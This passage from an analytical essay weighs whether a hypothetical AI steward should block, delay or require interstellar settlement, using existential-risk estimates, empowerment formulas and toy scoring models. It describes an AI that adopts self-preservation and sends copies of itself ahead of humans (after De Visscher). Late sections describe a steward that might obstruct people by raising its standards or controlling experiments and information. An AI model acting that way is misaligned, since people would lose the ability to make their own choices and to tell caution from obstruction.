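In the forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone (2025) extends the worry beyond machines. He grants that spreading out protects people from local disasters, but lists ten dangers that might destroy a civilization of any size. Such dangers are extremely correlated across settlements, as Ord said of vacuum collapse. Three of them spread through space by themselves, and some of these are much better supported than others.

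Stone treats self-replicating machines as certainly possible and puts the chance that they could end a galactic civilization at 75 percent. Physics clearly permits replication, since bacteria already copy themselves from raw materials. The 75 percent figure is much more doubtful, because the machines would have to find and defeat settlements that could prepare for them. Stone expects the attackers to win in the end, since a probe could study each defense and redesign itself, but he admits that most people he has talked to disagree.

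Strange matter is a hypothetical substance made of quarks that no longer belong to separate protons and neutrons. It might be more stable than ordinary matter, and a droplet might convert whatever it touched into more strange matter. Collisions between neutron stars might produce it, but nobody has found any. Stone estimates a 20 percent chance that it exists and thinks a very advanced civilization could probably contain it.

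Physicists also do not yet know whether vacuum collapse, or vacuum decay, is possible. Stone puts the chance that it is possible at 50 percent. He reports that it is exceedingly unlikely to begin spontaneously, even over cosmic timescales, but worries that future technology could concentrate enough energy to start it. Cosmic rays, some of them more energetic than any particle from an accelerator, have struck the Moon for more than 4 billion years without destroying it, so an accident involving either strange matter or vacuum decay seems very unlikely with present technology. This is weaker evidence about a machine designed to cause such a disaster.

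Stone calls his percentages guesses, and his conclusion depends more on numbers of people than on any single danger. A galaxy could contain hundreds of millions of independent star systems, and it would take only one to start a disaster. He thinks the likeliest motive would be a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. If each of N systems has a chance p of starting one in any century, the chance that somebody has done so after t centuries is

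1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

If p is one in a billion and there are 100 million systems, the chance is about 10 percent in the first century and 63 percent within ten centuries. Stone concludes that over long enough periods the chance is effectively 100 percent.

This follows only if the danger never falls, or falls too slowly. If the 10 percent risk halved every century, the total risk would level off at about 19 percent, however long the civilization lasted. The argument depends on whether people would get better at preventing these disasters faster than they invented new ways to cause them.

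Stone doubts they could do so without a government far stronger than any in history. That government would have to spread with the settlers or ahead of them, know every route to such a disaster, watch for it everywhere and have the power to stop it. He compares these requirements to a description of God and thinks only a superintelligent AI might meet them. He acknowledges how authoritarian this sounds. Since nobody has such a system, he would postpone interstellar settlement.

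A commenter objected that humanity would almost certainly create superintelligent AI long before it had an interstellar civilization, so the settled worlds would already be under the AI's control. Stone replied that the first mission is decisive, because it might leave before such an AI exists and start an expansion that nobody could stop. But he conceded that later ships could probably catch up. A ship travelling to the nearest star at one percent of the speed of light would arrive some 80 years after a ship that left 300 years later and went ten times as fast. A first launch would therefore be less final than he suggests, if the settlers agreed to join the system when it reached them.

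### Safety in numbers

Wright and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in their 2014 paper *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. They argue that threats to a species' existence shrink as it spreads. Once people lived across a large part of the Galaxy, even supernovae and gamma-ray bursts could not kill them all. Expansion could continue even if individual colonies kept dying out, as long as successful new ones appeared more often than old ones died.

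Messages between distant stars take longer than a human lifetime, so Wright and colleagues expect each settled system to develop its own culture and make its own decisions. They conclude that no single mistake or collapse would spread everywhere. Stone starts from the same delay but concludes that nobody could stop a system that made a fatal mistake. Which of them is right depends on how far the damage from such a mistake would spread.

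Wright and colleagues consider machines built to destroy all life in the Galaxy. They argue that by the time these arrived, colonies on the far side would have had millions of years to improve their technology. If the machines improved just as quickly and won, they would be an intelligent civilization spanning the Galaxy. That answer serves the paper's purpose of justifying a search for the waste heat of such civilizations, but the people the machines replaced would still be gone.

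Their account also shows that expansion would be hard to stop. If one culture decides to stay at home, other cultures and its own descendants can still expand. They calculate that settlers would fill the Galaxy within a billion years, even if ships were no faster than today's interplanetary probes and each settlement launched only one every 10,000 years.

### A model with both effects

A toy model can combine the two arguments. Its numbers are invented, and it is only an illustration. Suppose there are N settlements, counting Earth as one. Over some period each has a 50 percent chance of failing by itself, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of starting a catastrophe that destroys all of them. If all these chances are independent, the chance that humanity survives is

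(1 − 0.5^N) × 0.999^N

The first part is the chance that at least one settlement avoids a failure of its own, and it rises quickly toward 100 percent as N grows. The second is the chance that nobody starts the universal catastrophe, and it falls with each added settlement.

One settlement gives about a 50 percent chance of survival, and five give 96.4 percent. The chance peaks at 98.9 percent with nine. A tenth would add slightly less than 0.1 percentage points of protection and a slightly larger amount of danger. With 100 settlements the chance falls to 90.5 percent, and with 1,000 it falls to 36.8 percent, which is worse than with one.

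An objective that counted only survival could therefore favor building a few settlements and then stopping. Safer settlements would lower the best number, to three if each had a 10 percent chance of failing instead of 50. A less likely universal catastrophe would raise it, to 19 if the chance of failing stayed at 50 percent and the chance of catastrophe were one in a million per settlement. Even 1,000 settlements would then have a 99.9 percent chance of leaving survivors.

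The result also depends on how far the damage reaches and on which risks the settlements share:

| Assumption | 1 settlement | 9 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 98.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| A catastrophe destroys only the group of up to ten settlements where it starts | 50% | 98.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Ordinary failures strike all settlements or none | 50% | 49.6% | 45.2% | 18.4% |
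| One shared 0.1% chance of universal catastrophe, whatever the number of settlements | 50% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The universal catastrophe may be physically impossible (50% chance); if possible, each settlement has a 0.2% chance of starting it | 50% | 98.9% | 90.9% | 56.8% |

If distance confines every catastrophe to the group of settlements where it starts, there is no reason to stop expanding, and Wright and colleagues are right. If ordinary failures always strike everywhere at once, perhaps because all settlements run the same faulty software, more settlements add danger without adding protection. However, a single shared risk, such as a flaw in a safeguard that everyone uses, does not grow with the number of settlements.

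The last row fits vacuum decay better than the original model does. The laws of physics either allow it or don't, and the answer is the same for every settlement. If they don't, a million settlements are as safe from it as one. Stone instead multiplies separate small chances, which makes disaster look too certain. Before expansion goes far, it would therefore be very valuable to find out whether a danger is possible.

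Stopping at nine settlements would not keep humanity safe for long. Even if people replaced every lost settlement after each period, the nine would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting 100 periods. Someone would also have to enforce the limit, since any of the nine could found a tenth.

### Fragmentation and unsustainable growth

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, July 2026) also argues that more settlements would bring more danger. Like Torres, Harry expects distant settlements to grow apart. Millions of years later, the settlers' descendants might return with better weapons and take Earth because habitable planets are rare. He thinks this risk grows with time and with each new split. People can predict astronomical disasters but not how civilizations will develop, so he concludes that "fragmentation risk would thus outweigh astronomical risk."

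Harry gives no probabilities, and an unpredictable danger is not necessarily a large one. His ranking is still plausible for the near future, because natural threats from space are very small. The chance that another star passes within 100 times Earth's distance from the Sun is 1 percent per billion years, or about one in a billion per century. Even a small risk from fragmentation would exceed that. But the comparison leaves out disasters that people might cause on Earth, which are the main reason for wanting a second population.

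Harry prefers to keep Earth habitable with enormous machines. A sunshade would protect it as the Sun brightened, and fusion reactors in Jupiter's atmosphere would power an artificial sun. He calculates that the fuel could last 9.1 quadrillion years. If the sunshade failed, life on Earth would die within hours, so he adds spare shades. He acknowledges that any plan for surviving this long needs the yearly chance that humanity destroys itself to be near zero. He thinks a civilization that had to leave should move all at once. That would avoid a split but leave no second population.

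Expansion might also fail if it is too fast. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) suggests that nobody has seen a galactic civilization because exponential growth cannot last. Human populations that grow this way often, and perhaps always, exhaust their resources. Civilizations elsewhere may have grown slowly, or grown quickly and collapsed.

The speed of light does set a limit. Suppose a civilization's use of resources grows by a fraction g each year, and those resources are spread evenly through space. The radius of the region it occupies must then grow by about g/3 a year, and its edge would have to move faster than light once the radius passed

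R = 3c/g

where c is the speed of light. With growth of 1 percent a year, that happens at 300 light-years, which is also the maximum radius Ellery reports from a 2002 model of this limit. Growth would have to slow down there, if not long before.

Wright and colleagues see no reason why reaching such a limit must cause a permanent collapse, or why a collapse around one star would spread to others. They also point out that settlers may leave for reasons other than crowding, as many Europeans did when they crossed the oceans. Haqq-Misra and Baum acknowledge that humanity might safely grow until it had filled the solar system. They say the lack of any sign of alien civilizations makes a need for sustainable growth on Earth more likely but doesn't prove it.

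Sustainable growth could still produce many settlements. In the slow expansion Wright and colleagues describe, ships take about 100,000 years to reach the nearest stars, and the home world launches one every 10,000 years. Humanity would have more than nine settlements within about 200,000 years, even if no world's population or energy use grew.

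## How future options enter the calculation

People hope space settlement will bring them more than survival. More settlements would give them more places to live, ways of living and projects to attempt. A steward charged with protecting humanity's potential would have to give these options some weight, and it would need a way to measure them in order to compare them with a risk of extinction.

### Measuring options in bits

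Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a measure that applies to any agent, from a bacterium to a person. They started from the observation that more options usually make an agent better off. A player of the board game Othello tends to do better with more available moves, and money gives a person more opportunities. But counting possible actions is not enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat an agent's actions as a message and its later situation as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the most information that such a message can carry:

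E = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses after the last action, and I is the mutual information between A and S, which is the average number of bits of information that S provides about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Someone facing eight doors to eight different rooms has 3 bits. If four of the doors lead to the same room, only five outcomes remain and empowerment falls to about 2.3 bits. If the room is random no matter which door the person opens, empowerment is zero.

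The dead cannot act or sense anything, so their empowerment is zero. A prisoner's empowerment may also be low, but a prisoner can be released, whereas extinction leaves nobody to restore anyone's options. If humanity has a chance s of surviving and would have E bits of empowerment if it did, its expected empowerment is s × E. Any fall in s therefore reduces the expected empowerment of all later generations by the same proportion.

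In a small simulation in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), an agent in a world of blocks tries only to increase its empowerment. It deals with hazards in ways that make more of its world accessible and keep it alive. It stays alive without being told to, because it could do very little if it died.

### Whose options count

Suppose space offers 1,024 sites for a settlement. A person who can choose one of them has 10 bits of choice, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A society that decides independently whether to settle each site can produce 2¹⁰²⁴ different patterns of settlement, so it has 1,024 bits. Doubling the number of sites gives the person one more bit and the society 1,024 more.

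The difference matters when opening new sites is risky. Suppose that opening another 1,024 sites might kill everyone, and that a steward wants the highest expected number of bits. If it counts the single person's choice, it should accept a risk of up to 9.1 percent, because a 90.9 percent chance of 11 bits is worth the same as a certain 10. If it counts the society's choices, it should accept a risk of up to 50 percent for the same sites. Both limits would seem reckless to most people. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013), a review of early research on the measure, warns that the measure's general definition leaves open several choices about how to apply it, and that these choices can change the result.

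The society's 1,024 bits would not count as empowerment for anybody on Earth, because Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that reach the agent's own senses. A person on Earth directing a project on Mars could send an order, see the result and correct it about 32 times a day, even when the planets are far apart. At the nearest star, the same person could do so about nine times in 80 years. Their empowerment there would be zero over any period shorter than the 8.5 years a signal takes to make the round trip.

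Founding new settlements takes longer still. Ivliev estimates that even at ten percent of the speed of light, a probe would need about 1,000 years to cross 100 light-years. The people who launched it would never learn what it made possible, so nearly all the growth in options from interstellar settlement would go to new people living at the distant sites. A steward could value this growth enormously if it counted everybody who might ever live, but would value it little if it counted only people alive today.

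Giving one group more options can also leave another with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines this problem for AI assistants, which can reduce a bystander's options by increasing those of the person they help. Settlers who learned to move large asteroids would gain options, but people on Earth might lose some if they had to live under the threat of an impact.

### Adding up human power

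In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham propose a way to combine the options of many people. They want an AI that increases human power and distributes it fairly among people without guessing what anyone wants. They do not apply the idea to space settlement, but their design choices have large consequences for it.

Their calculation begins with all the goals that a person might have. For each goal, C is the chance that the person would attain it, reduced if success would take a long time. Individual power in bits is

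I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that favors reliable outcomes. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it at 2. A sure choice between two outcomes is then worth one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth nothing, because 4 × (½)² is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. If settlers had only an even chance of establishing themselves at whichever of the 1,024 sites they chose, the choice would be worth 8 bits instead of 10.

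The formula also allows for human error, so more destinations do not always give people more power unless they also get better at choosing among them. Suppose the chance of picking the intended item from a list of k items is e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means better judgment. With β at 5, someone choosing among 1,024 sites would get the intended one only about 13 percent of the time, and the choice would be worth about 4.0 bits. A choice among 147 sites would be worth more, about 5.2 bits.

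To combine individuals, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the following total from a list of axioms:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum now runs over people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least power. One axiom is that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. Another is that some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can offset them. With ξ at 1, if two people have one yes-or-no choice each, no gain to one can compensate for taking away the other's choice. Guaranteeing the same protection against gains to a billion other people would require a ξ of about 30.

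Suppose that 1,024 people live on Earth with 20 bits each, and that a settlement adds 1,024 more people. With ξ at 1, the usual ways of adding up give very different results:

| Measure | No settlement | Settlers have 20 bits each | Settlers have 10 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of everyone's bits | 20,480 | 40,960 | 30,720 |
| Average per person | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Heitzig and Potham's total | 10 | 9 | about 0 |

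Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, each new person lowers the total, even if that person is as free as everyone else. The total falls much further if the settlers are less free than people on Earth, as they might well be in one pressurized town. A steward using this formula would have equally strong reasons to stop the settlers from leaving and to improve their lives once they had left.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a more limited use of the formula, in which an AI pursues some other goal but may not take actions that would lower human power in the long run. This rule would forbid an expedition whose only effect was to double the number of equally free people.

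Extinction exposes a more serious problem. If the 1,024 people on Earth died and the steward counted each of them as having zero bits, the total would fall from 10 to −10. If it left them out, the sum would have no terms and the total would rise without limit, making an empty world the best possible result. Heitzig and Potham's model has a fixed set of people, so the problem does not arise in their examples, and they acknowledge that applying the model on a very large scale would raise questions of population ethics. Anyone using the formula to decide about settlement would first have to specify how it treats the dead and the unborn.

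If the dead do count as having zero bits, the formula is far more cautious than an average of bits. Suppose again that everyone has 10 bits and that opening new sites would raise this to 11. With all the exponents set to 1, the simplest case, the steward should accept a risk of extinction of at most one in 2,047, or about 0.05 percent. Even unlimited new options would justify a risk of no more than one in 1,024. If people already had 20 bits each, that upper limit would be about one in a million.

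With these settings, no growth in options could make up for even a 0.1 percentage point increase in extinction risk. The refuge in Turyshev's example lowers that risk by 0.63 points over a century, so its effect on survival would matter more than any options it added. A steward that added up bits could reach the opposite conclusion, because a large new population would multiply the total.

Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that faces this kind of limit. It opens a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls some part of the world, and gives a person the ones they can use. If a growing share of the switches would destroy the world, and the robot sometimes presses one by mistake, it eventually does better to stop opening boxes, though it might still open the next one by mistake. As in the earlier model of N settlements, expansion helps up to a point and then does harm.

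Heitzig and Potham make another suggestion that would favor settlement. People who depend on a helpful AI lose much of their power if it fails, and the paper proposes that the AI plan as though it had some chance of breaking down or becoming corrupted at every step. If that chance were 0.1 percent a year, the AI would have a 63 percent chance of failing within a thousand years. A settlement that could manage without the AI would then be valuable partly because it was independent.

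The experimental evidence is slight. In all five training runs in a small simulated grid, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows the objective can produce helpful behavior in a very simple world with one person, but it is almost no evidence about decisions that affect billions of people over centuries. Heitzig and Potham themselves call for thorough independent testing.

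### How much the distant future counts

Most options that settlement could create are far in the future, so their value depends on the discount rate, which is how much weight a benefit loses for each year of delay. Heitzig and Potham's simulation used a factor of 0.99 per step. If a step were a year, options 30 years away would keep 74 percent of their weight, and options 500 years away about 0.7 percent. If a step were a day, options one year away would keep 2.6 percent. In their later paper, the preference for having power sooner is an axiom, so it is a value judgment rather than a finding.

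Discounting shrinks future dangers as well as future benefits. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, all the time after year 500 has about 0.7 percent of the total weight, even if humanity lasts forever. A protective AI that used this rate, and valued each year equally before discounting, would accept certain extinction in year 500 in return for making every earlier year 1 percent better. That trade is hard to reconcile with a mandate to protect humanity.

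One good reason to discount later benefits is that people may not be alive to enjoy them. Ord estimates existential risk at one in six per century. If that risk never changed, benefits 500 years away would keep about 40 percent of their weight. But a steward that already includes extinction risk in its calculations should not count it again in the discount rate.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) examines delays in space settlement without discounting future lives. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every delay wastes energy that could have supported people. Bostrom estimated that at least 100 trillion potential human lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny fraction of their resources,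 while extinction wastes all of them. By his estimate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the loss at roughly one part in five billion of the reachable universe each year. A formula in Kipping (2026), *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, a paper on how self-spreading machines could fill the universe, makes it possible to check the figure. The distance that travelers can cover, measured on a map of the universe as it is today, is

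χ = ∫ (u / a) dt

where u is their speed and a is the size of the universe relative to its size now. As a grows, each year of travel covers less of the map. Travelers who could move at the speed of light and left today would eventually reach galaxies now about 16.5 billion light-years away. Leaving a year later would reduce that radius by one light-year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the loss is 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or about one in 5.5 billion, close to Ord's figure.

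A delay of 1,000 years would therefore shrink the reachable universe by about one five-millionth. If the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies people can reach, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.00002 percentage points would make up for the whole delay. By Bostrom's figures, the cut needed would be at most 0.0001 percentage points, which is still minute.

Speed matters much more than the starting date. Halving the speed of the ships halves the radius they can reach and cuts the volume to an eighth. A thousand years of research would be worth the delay if it made ships faster by about one part in 15 million. However, delay could lose far more if a rival civilization took the galaxies first. It would not take many rivals. Kipping calculates that if machines spread at a tenth of the speed of light, about one launch per million galaxies would have been enough to fill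 half the universe by now.

A steward deciding whether to delay settlement should therefore give far more weight to the effect on survival than to the galaxies lost. Over a thousand years, the refuge in Turyshev's example would remove about 8.3 percentage points of extinction risk. Waiting that long to build it would give up that protection, a loss more than 400,000 times the 0.00002 points that the galaxies are worth. Waiting would still be right if settlement created more than 8.3 points of new risk that the delay could prevent, but Bostrom's argument does not establish whether it would.

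The argument also depends on caring about people who do not yet exist. Someone who cares only about people alive today would have little reason to value a settlement a thousand years from now, unless medicine could keep those people alive until then.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be valuable if it gives people time to learn. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop natural areas when development would be irreversible. They showed that the prospect of better information is a reason to hold back, even for someone indifferent to risk, because people who wait can still develop the land later.

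Suppose that founding a settlement has a 60 percent chance of turning out well, worth +100, and a 40 percent chance of turning out badly, worth −100. Founding it now is worth 60 − 40 = 20 on average. If people waited until they knew which case was true, they would go ahead only in the good one. That would be worth 60 on average, or 57 if the delay reduced the value by 5 percent. Even with that reduction, waiting is worth 37 more than founding the settlement now, although founding it now also looks worthwhile.

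This advantage depends on how much people learn. Waiting for a study's result would be worth 38 if the study gave the right answer 80 percent of the time, but only 19 if it were right 60 percent of the time, slightly less than going ahead at once. To justify the delay, the study must be right at least about 61 percent of the time.

People can learn some of what they need to know without founding a permanent settlement. Animal experiments in orbit can test the effects of low gravity, and physicists can study whether vacuum collapse is possible. It is much harder to learn in advance whether independent settlements would keep the peace, and another century of waiting might reveal little.

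Waiting also leaves humanity without a refuge. Suppose civilization is worth 1,000 on the same scale, and the +100 covers only benefits other than survival, so that the refuge does not count twice. Each percentage point of extinction risk then lowers the expected value by 10. Waiting loses its advantage of 37 once it adds about 3.7 percentage points of extinction risk that settling now would avoid. The 0.63 points in Turyshev's example would not be enough to cancel that advantage.

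Whether a steward that places a much higher value on survival should be in more of a hurry to settle depends on what the bad case involves. If the −100 stands for wasted money and some ordinary suffering, raising the value of civilization to a million lowers the break-even point to 0.0037 percentage points, and almost any protection justifies settling now. But if the −100 stands for a 10 percent chance that the settlement leads to extinction, it becomes −100,000 at a value of a million, and the break-even point rises slightly, from 3.7 points to almost 4. In that case, a higher value on survival gives no reason to hurry, because it adds weight to the danger of settling as well as the danger of waiting.

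An AI can check before an irreversible step without checking forever. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's later paper, a person giving orders to a robot makes a mistake 10 percent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent. On a scale where immediate, certain success scores 1, obeying the first order scores 0.891, asking for confirmation once scores 0.964, and asking twice scores 0.958. The robot does best to ask once and then obey, since a person whose orders it never carried out would have no real choice.

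Extinction is irreversible, while settlement becomes harder to reverse as it grows. The crew of an outpost can go home, and people on Earth can stop supplying a settlement that still depends on them if they evacuate the residents. Once a settlement is self-sufficient, people on Earth could end it only by persuading the residents to leave or by using force. Within a few years of launch, a self-replicating probe sent to another star might be impossible to recall. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for such a probe than for a small base on the Moon, which could also provide some of the information people would be waiting for.

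## When an AI steward would block, delay or require settlement

A steward setting policy on settlement would have to weigh changes in humanity's chance of survival against changes in its future options. The scoring rule below is only an illustration with invented numbers, but it shows what could make a steward switch from one policy to another:

score = P × (1 + λg)

P is the chance that humanity survives the period under study, and g is the growth in its options if it does, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for the most that any of the policies would bring. λ (lambda) is the weight the steward puts on this growth. If λ is 0, only survival counts, and if λ is 1, surviving with g = 1 is worth twice as much as surviving with g = 0.

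| | Block | Delay | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in options, g | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Chance of survival in case one | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Chance of survival in case two | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

### Where the choice switches

In case one, settlement protects people more than it endangers them, and waiting makes it safer still because people can run experiments before they go. A steward that counted only survival would delay settlement. One that also gave enough weight (λ) to options would require it, because a mandate brings slightly more of them. Delay scores 0.93 + 0.837λ and a mandate scores 0.91 + 0.91λ, so the mandate scores higher when λ is above 0.02 / 0.073, or about 0.27. A block never has the highest score.

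In case two, settlement creates more danger than it removes. A block is best when λ is close to zero, but its score stays at 0.90 however much the steward values options. Delay scores 0.89 + 0.801λ and overtakes the block at a λ of about 0.012. A mandate lowers survival by another four percentage points and adds little growth, so it overtakes delay only when λ is above about 0.82.

A λ of 0.012 means that all the new options together make survival about 1 percent more valuable. Most people would value them more highly. With numbers like these, only a steward that cared about almost nothing except survival would choose a permanent block. But a large weight on options is dangerous too. With λ at 0.27, the steward would prefer delay to a block even if delay cut the chance of survival from 90 percent to 73 percent. With λ at 1, it would accept a fall to 48 percent.

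Small changes to the inputs move the switch from delay to mandate a long way:

| Change to the inputs | Case one: mandate wins above | Case two: mandate wins above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Survival under a mandate is one point higher | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Survival under a mandate is one point lower | 0.48 | 1.28 |
| Delay keeps 95% of the growth in options | 0.75 | 8.9 |
| Delay keeps 98% | never | never |
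| Delay keeps 90%, but has a 30% chance of never ending | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Nobody can estimate these survival chances to within one point. If each estimate in case one had an independent standard error of three points, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that a block was really safer than delay. Errors common to all the policies matter much less. If a danger that no policy affected cut every survival chance by a tenth, the switches would happen at the same values of λ.

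The figure of 0.9 for delay may be too low. Waiting 1,000 years would lose only about one five-millionth of the reachable universe, by the estimates of cosmic expansion described earlier. If options were measured by reachable galaxies, delay would keep almost all of the growth, and a mandate would never be the best choice in either case. However, the last row of the table shows that the steward has much more reason to act now if a delay might never end.

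A steward charged with preventing existential risk might regard permanent confinement to Earth as nearly as bad as extinction. In this rule, that view means a very large λ, such as 9, which makes survival without new options worth a tenth of survival with all of them. A mandate then scores highest in both cases, unless delay keeps almost all of the growth.

### What a rational AI might choose

Three writers on the Fermi paradox have described what advanced AI would do about expansion into space. Each had to assume what the AI's goals would be, though none was designing a steward.

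Ivliev summarizes Popov's 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* as arguing that an AI in charge of a civilization's large decisions would drop expansion driven mainly by prestige or romance. A steward using the scoring rule would do the same, since prestige contributes to neither P nor g. It would still have to assess whether settlement improved survival or opened up options, and Popov's argument does not show that those reasons fail.

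Ivliev replies that what counts as rational depends on an agent's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve life and knowledge would have good reason to send backups to other stars, even if it had no interest in flags or heroic crews. He imagines probes of about 10 kilograms carrying archives, genomes and instruments. They would lie dormant for long periods, communicate rarely and leave living worlds alone. His condition for sending them is

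pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy or reset a civilization living in one place, V is the value it puts on its survival and heritage, and c is the cost of the backups as a share of its energy budget.

By Ivliev's figures, the energy needed to launch a probe looks tiny. At one percent of the speed of light, a 10-kilogram probe has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which humanity now uses in a little over two seconds. For a civilization with 500 times as much power, launching one every year would take about one part in 7 billion of its energy. Building the probes and engines would take more, but even a thousandfold increase would leave the total a very small share.

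His condition leaves out any induced risk from the backups themselves. It also takes for granted that they would work. A fuller version is

(rp − q)V > c

where r is the chance that a backup restores the civilization after a catastrophe, and q is the extinction risk that the program adds over the same period. If c is close to zero, the test is simply whether rp is larger than q. With a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a 10 percent chance that the backup works, the program must add less than 0.1 percentage points of risk. Low cost, the main strength of Ivliev's argument, does nothing to show that it would.

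Ivliev takes the danger of replication seriously and wants local audits, limits on copying and a way to shut down each probe. But quiet expansion can still be very large. In his example, a civilization launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to reach every star system within 100 light-years. Each successful probe then builds two or three more, and within a few million years there are between a million and a billion of them. If each of a billion probes had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of starting an unstoppable catastrophe, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be 63 percent.

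He also argues that advanced civilizations are unlikely to all refuse to expand, because a minority would want backups even if most did not. That is reasonable for a galaxy full of separate civilizations, but it is weak evidence of what humanity would do under a steward, which could stop the minority from leaving.

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) describes the closest match to a survival-weighted steward. De Visscher imagines people sending out a self-replicating AI to find habitable planets and make them fit for life, with a mandate to maximize the probability that the human race survives. He expects the AI to adopt two goals of its own in pursuit of that mandate, preserving itself and becoming more intelligent so that it can preserve itself better.

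Gamma-ray bursts and similar events can cause destruction across many light-years. De Visscher's AI would therefore begin with very long jumps, possibly tens of thousands of light-years, at a significant fraction of the speed of light. It would set up stores of intelligence at each new site, link them to its existing sites, and explore the space between them later. AI would end up almost everywhere, and biological intelligence would be sparse.

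De Visscher calls this account "speculative at best," and his calculations do not test it. They use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and how long civilizations last. He ran the equation many times with random values for these factors. In his main case, AI dominated the Milky Way in 48 percent of the runs, biological intelligence in 16 percent, and the rest had neither.

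However, De Visscher assumed that AI would spread faster, so he counted AI as dominant in any run with at least one detectable AI. In another scenario, AI dominated in 48 percent of runs and biological civilizations in 29 percent, even though the typical number of biological civilizations was about 100 times the typical number of AIs. The AI in the story also starts with orders to settle other planets, so the story cannot show that a survival mandate alone would lead an AI to expand.

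The self-preservation in De Visscher's account is more relevant to a steward. An AI that believed human survival depended on it might send copies of itself to other stars long before it sent any people. If the people on Earth then died, the AI would have failed in its mandate even though its copies survived, unless the copies could raise new humans from stored embryos or genetic data.

### Delay and the long reflection

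Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have given a broader argument for delay. Both use the term "long reflection" for a long, safe period in which humanity works out what kind of future would be best before it commits itself. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first bring existential risk down to a low and lasting level, then reflect, and only afterwards take large, irreversible steps. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill worries that one set of values could become permanent before anyone knows whether they are good.

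Interstellar settlement could be a step of this kind. The first groups to leave might claim most of the reachable stars and pass on their own laws and beliefs, and people on Earth could not call them back if they later changed their minds. A steward following Ord's sequence could still allow outposts, whose crews can come home, and perhaps supplied settlements, while people decided whether to settle other star systems.

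The long reflection also assumes that humanity is already fairly safe. If the danger on Earth is high, reflection without a refuge leaves everyone exposed for as long as it lasts. The steward might reduce that danger itself, but the safer it made Earth, the less risk each further century of waiting would carry, and the harder it would be to justify ending the delay.

Suppose that settling now would add two percentage points of extinction risk, and that research halves this figure every century. Waiting one century removes one point, waiting a second removes half a point, and so on. If each century without a refuge adds 0.1 points of risk, a steward that counts only survival should allow settlement after four centuries, because waiting a fifth would add more risk than it removed. If the steward makes Earth so safe that each century of waiting adds only 0.001 points, it should wait ten centuries.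 If waiting adds no risk, the delay never ends, because another century always makes settlement slightly safer.

In that last case, the steward makes the same reasonable-looking choice to delay every century, so people remain on Earth even though it never decides on a permanent block. If it gave even a small weight to people's options, it would eventually end the delay, because another century of waiting would add too little safety to make up for the options people lacked.

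Another weakness is that the steward would control the conditions. It might require proof that settlements would never fight, which nobody could supply, or raise the standard each time people came close to meeting it. It could do this in good faith, since research often uncovers new dangers. If the steward also ran the experiments and interpreted the results, people would have no independent way to tell caution from obstruction.

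Some conditions would be much easier to check. One might require several generations of healthy mammals raised in Martian gravity. Another might require a signed agreement on moving asteroids, with inspectors the steward doesn't control. People could also have the ban expire on a fixed date unless they voted to renew it, as Goertzel gave his AI Nanny a time limit. Those who wanted to continue the delay would then have to win the vote, but settlement might begin before it was safe because voters could not agree.

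A powerful guardian could also make reflection less free. People may change their minds by trying different ways of living, and a ban on leaving Earth would rule out some of them. The steward would also influence the debate if people relied on it for information. MacAskill recognizes that a society may have to make some rules permanent to keep other questions open. A ban on interstellar launches might be such a rule, but then people would need a way to repeal it that the steward could not obstruct.

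### Permission with limits

A steward could avoid much of this problem by permitting settlement but restricting its most dangerous forms. Suppose that in case two, strict limits on weapons and replication let people build a refuge without creating much new danger. Survival under limited permission might then be 0.92, with a growth in options of 0.6. This policy would beat a block at every value of λ, and it would beat delay when λ was below about 0.12. Above that, delay would score higher because it would eventually allow more. If the limits failed and survival was only 0.88, delay would be better at every λ.

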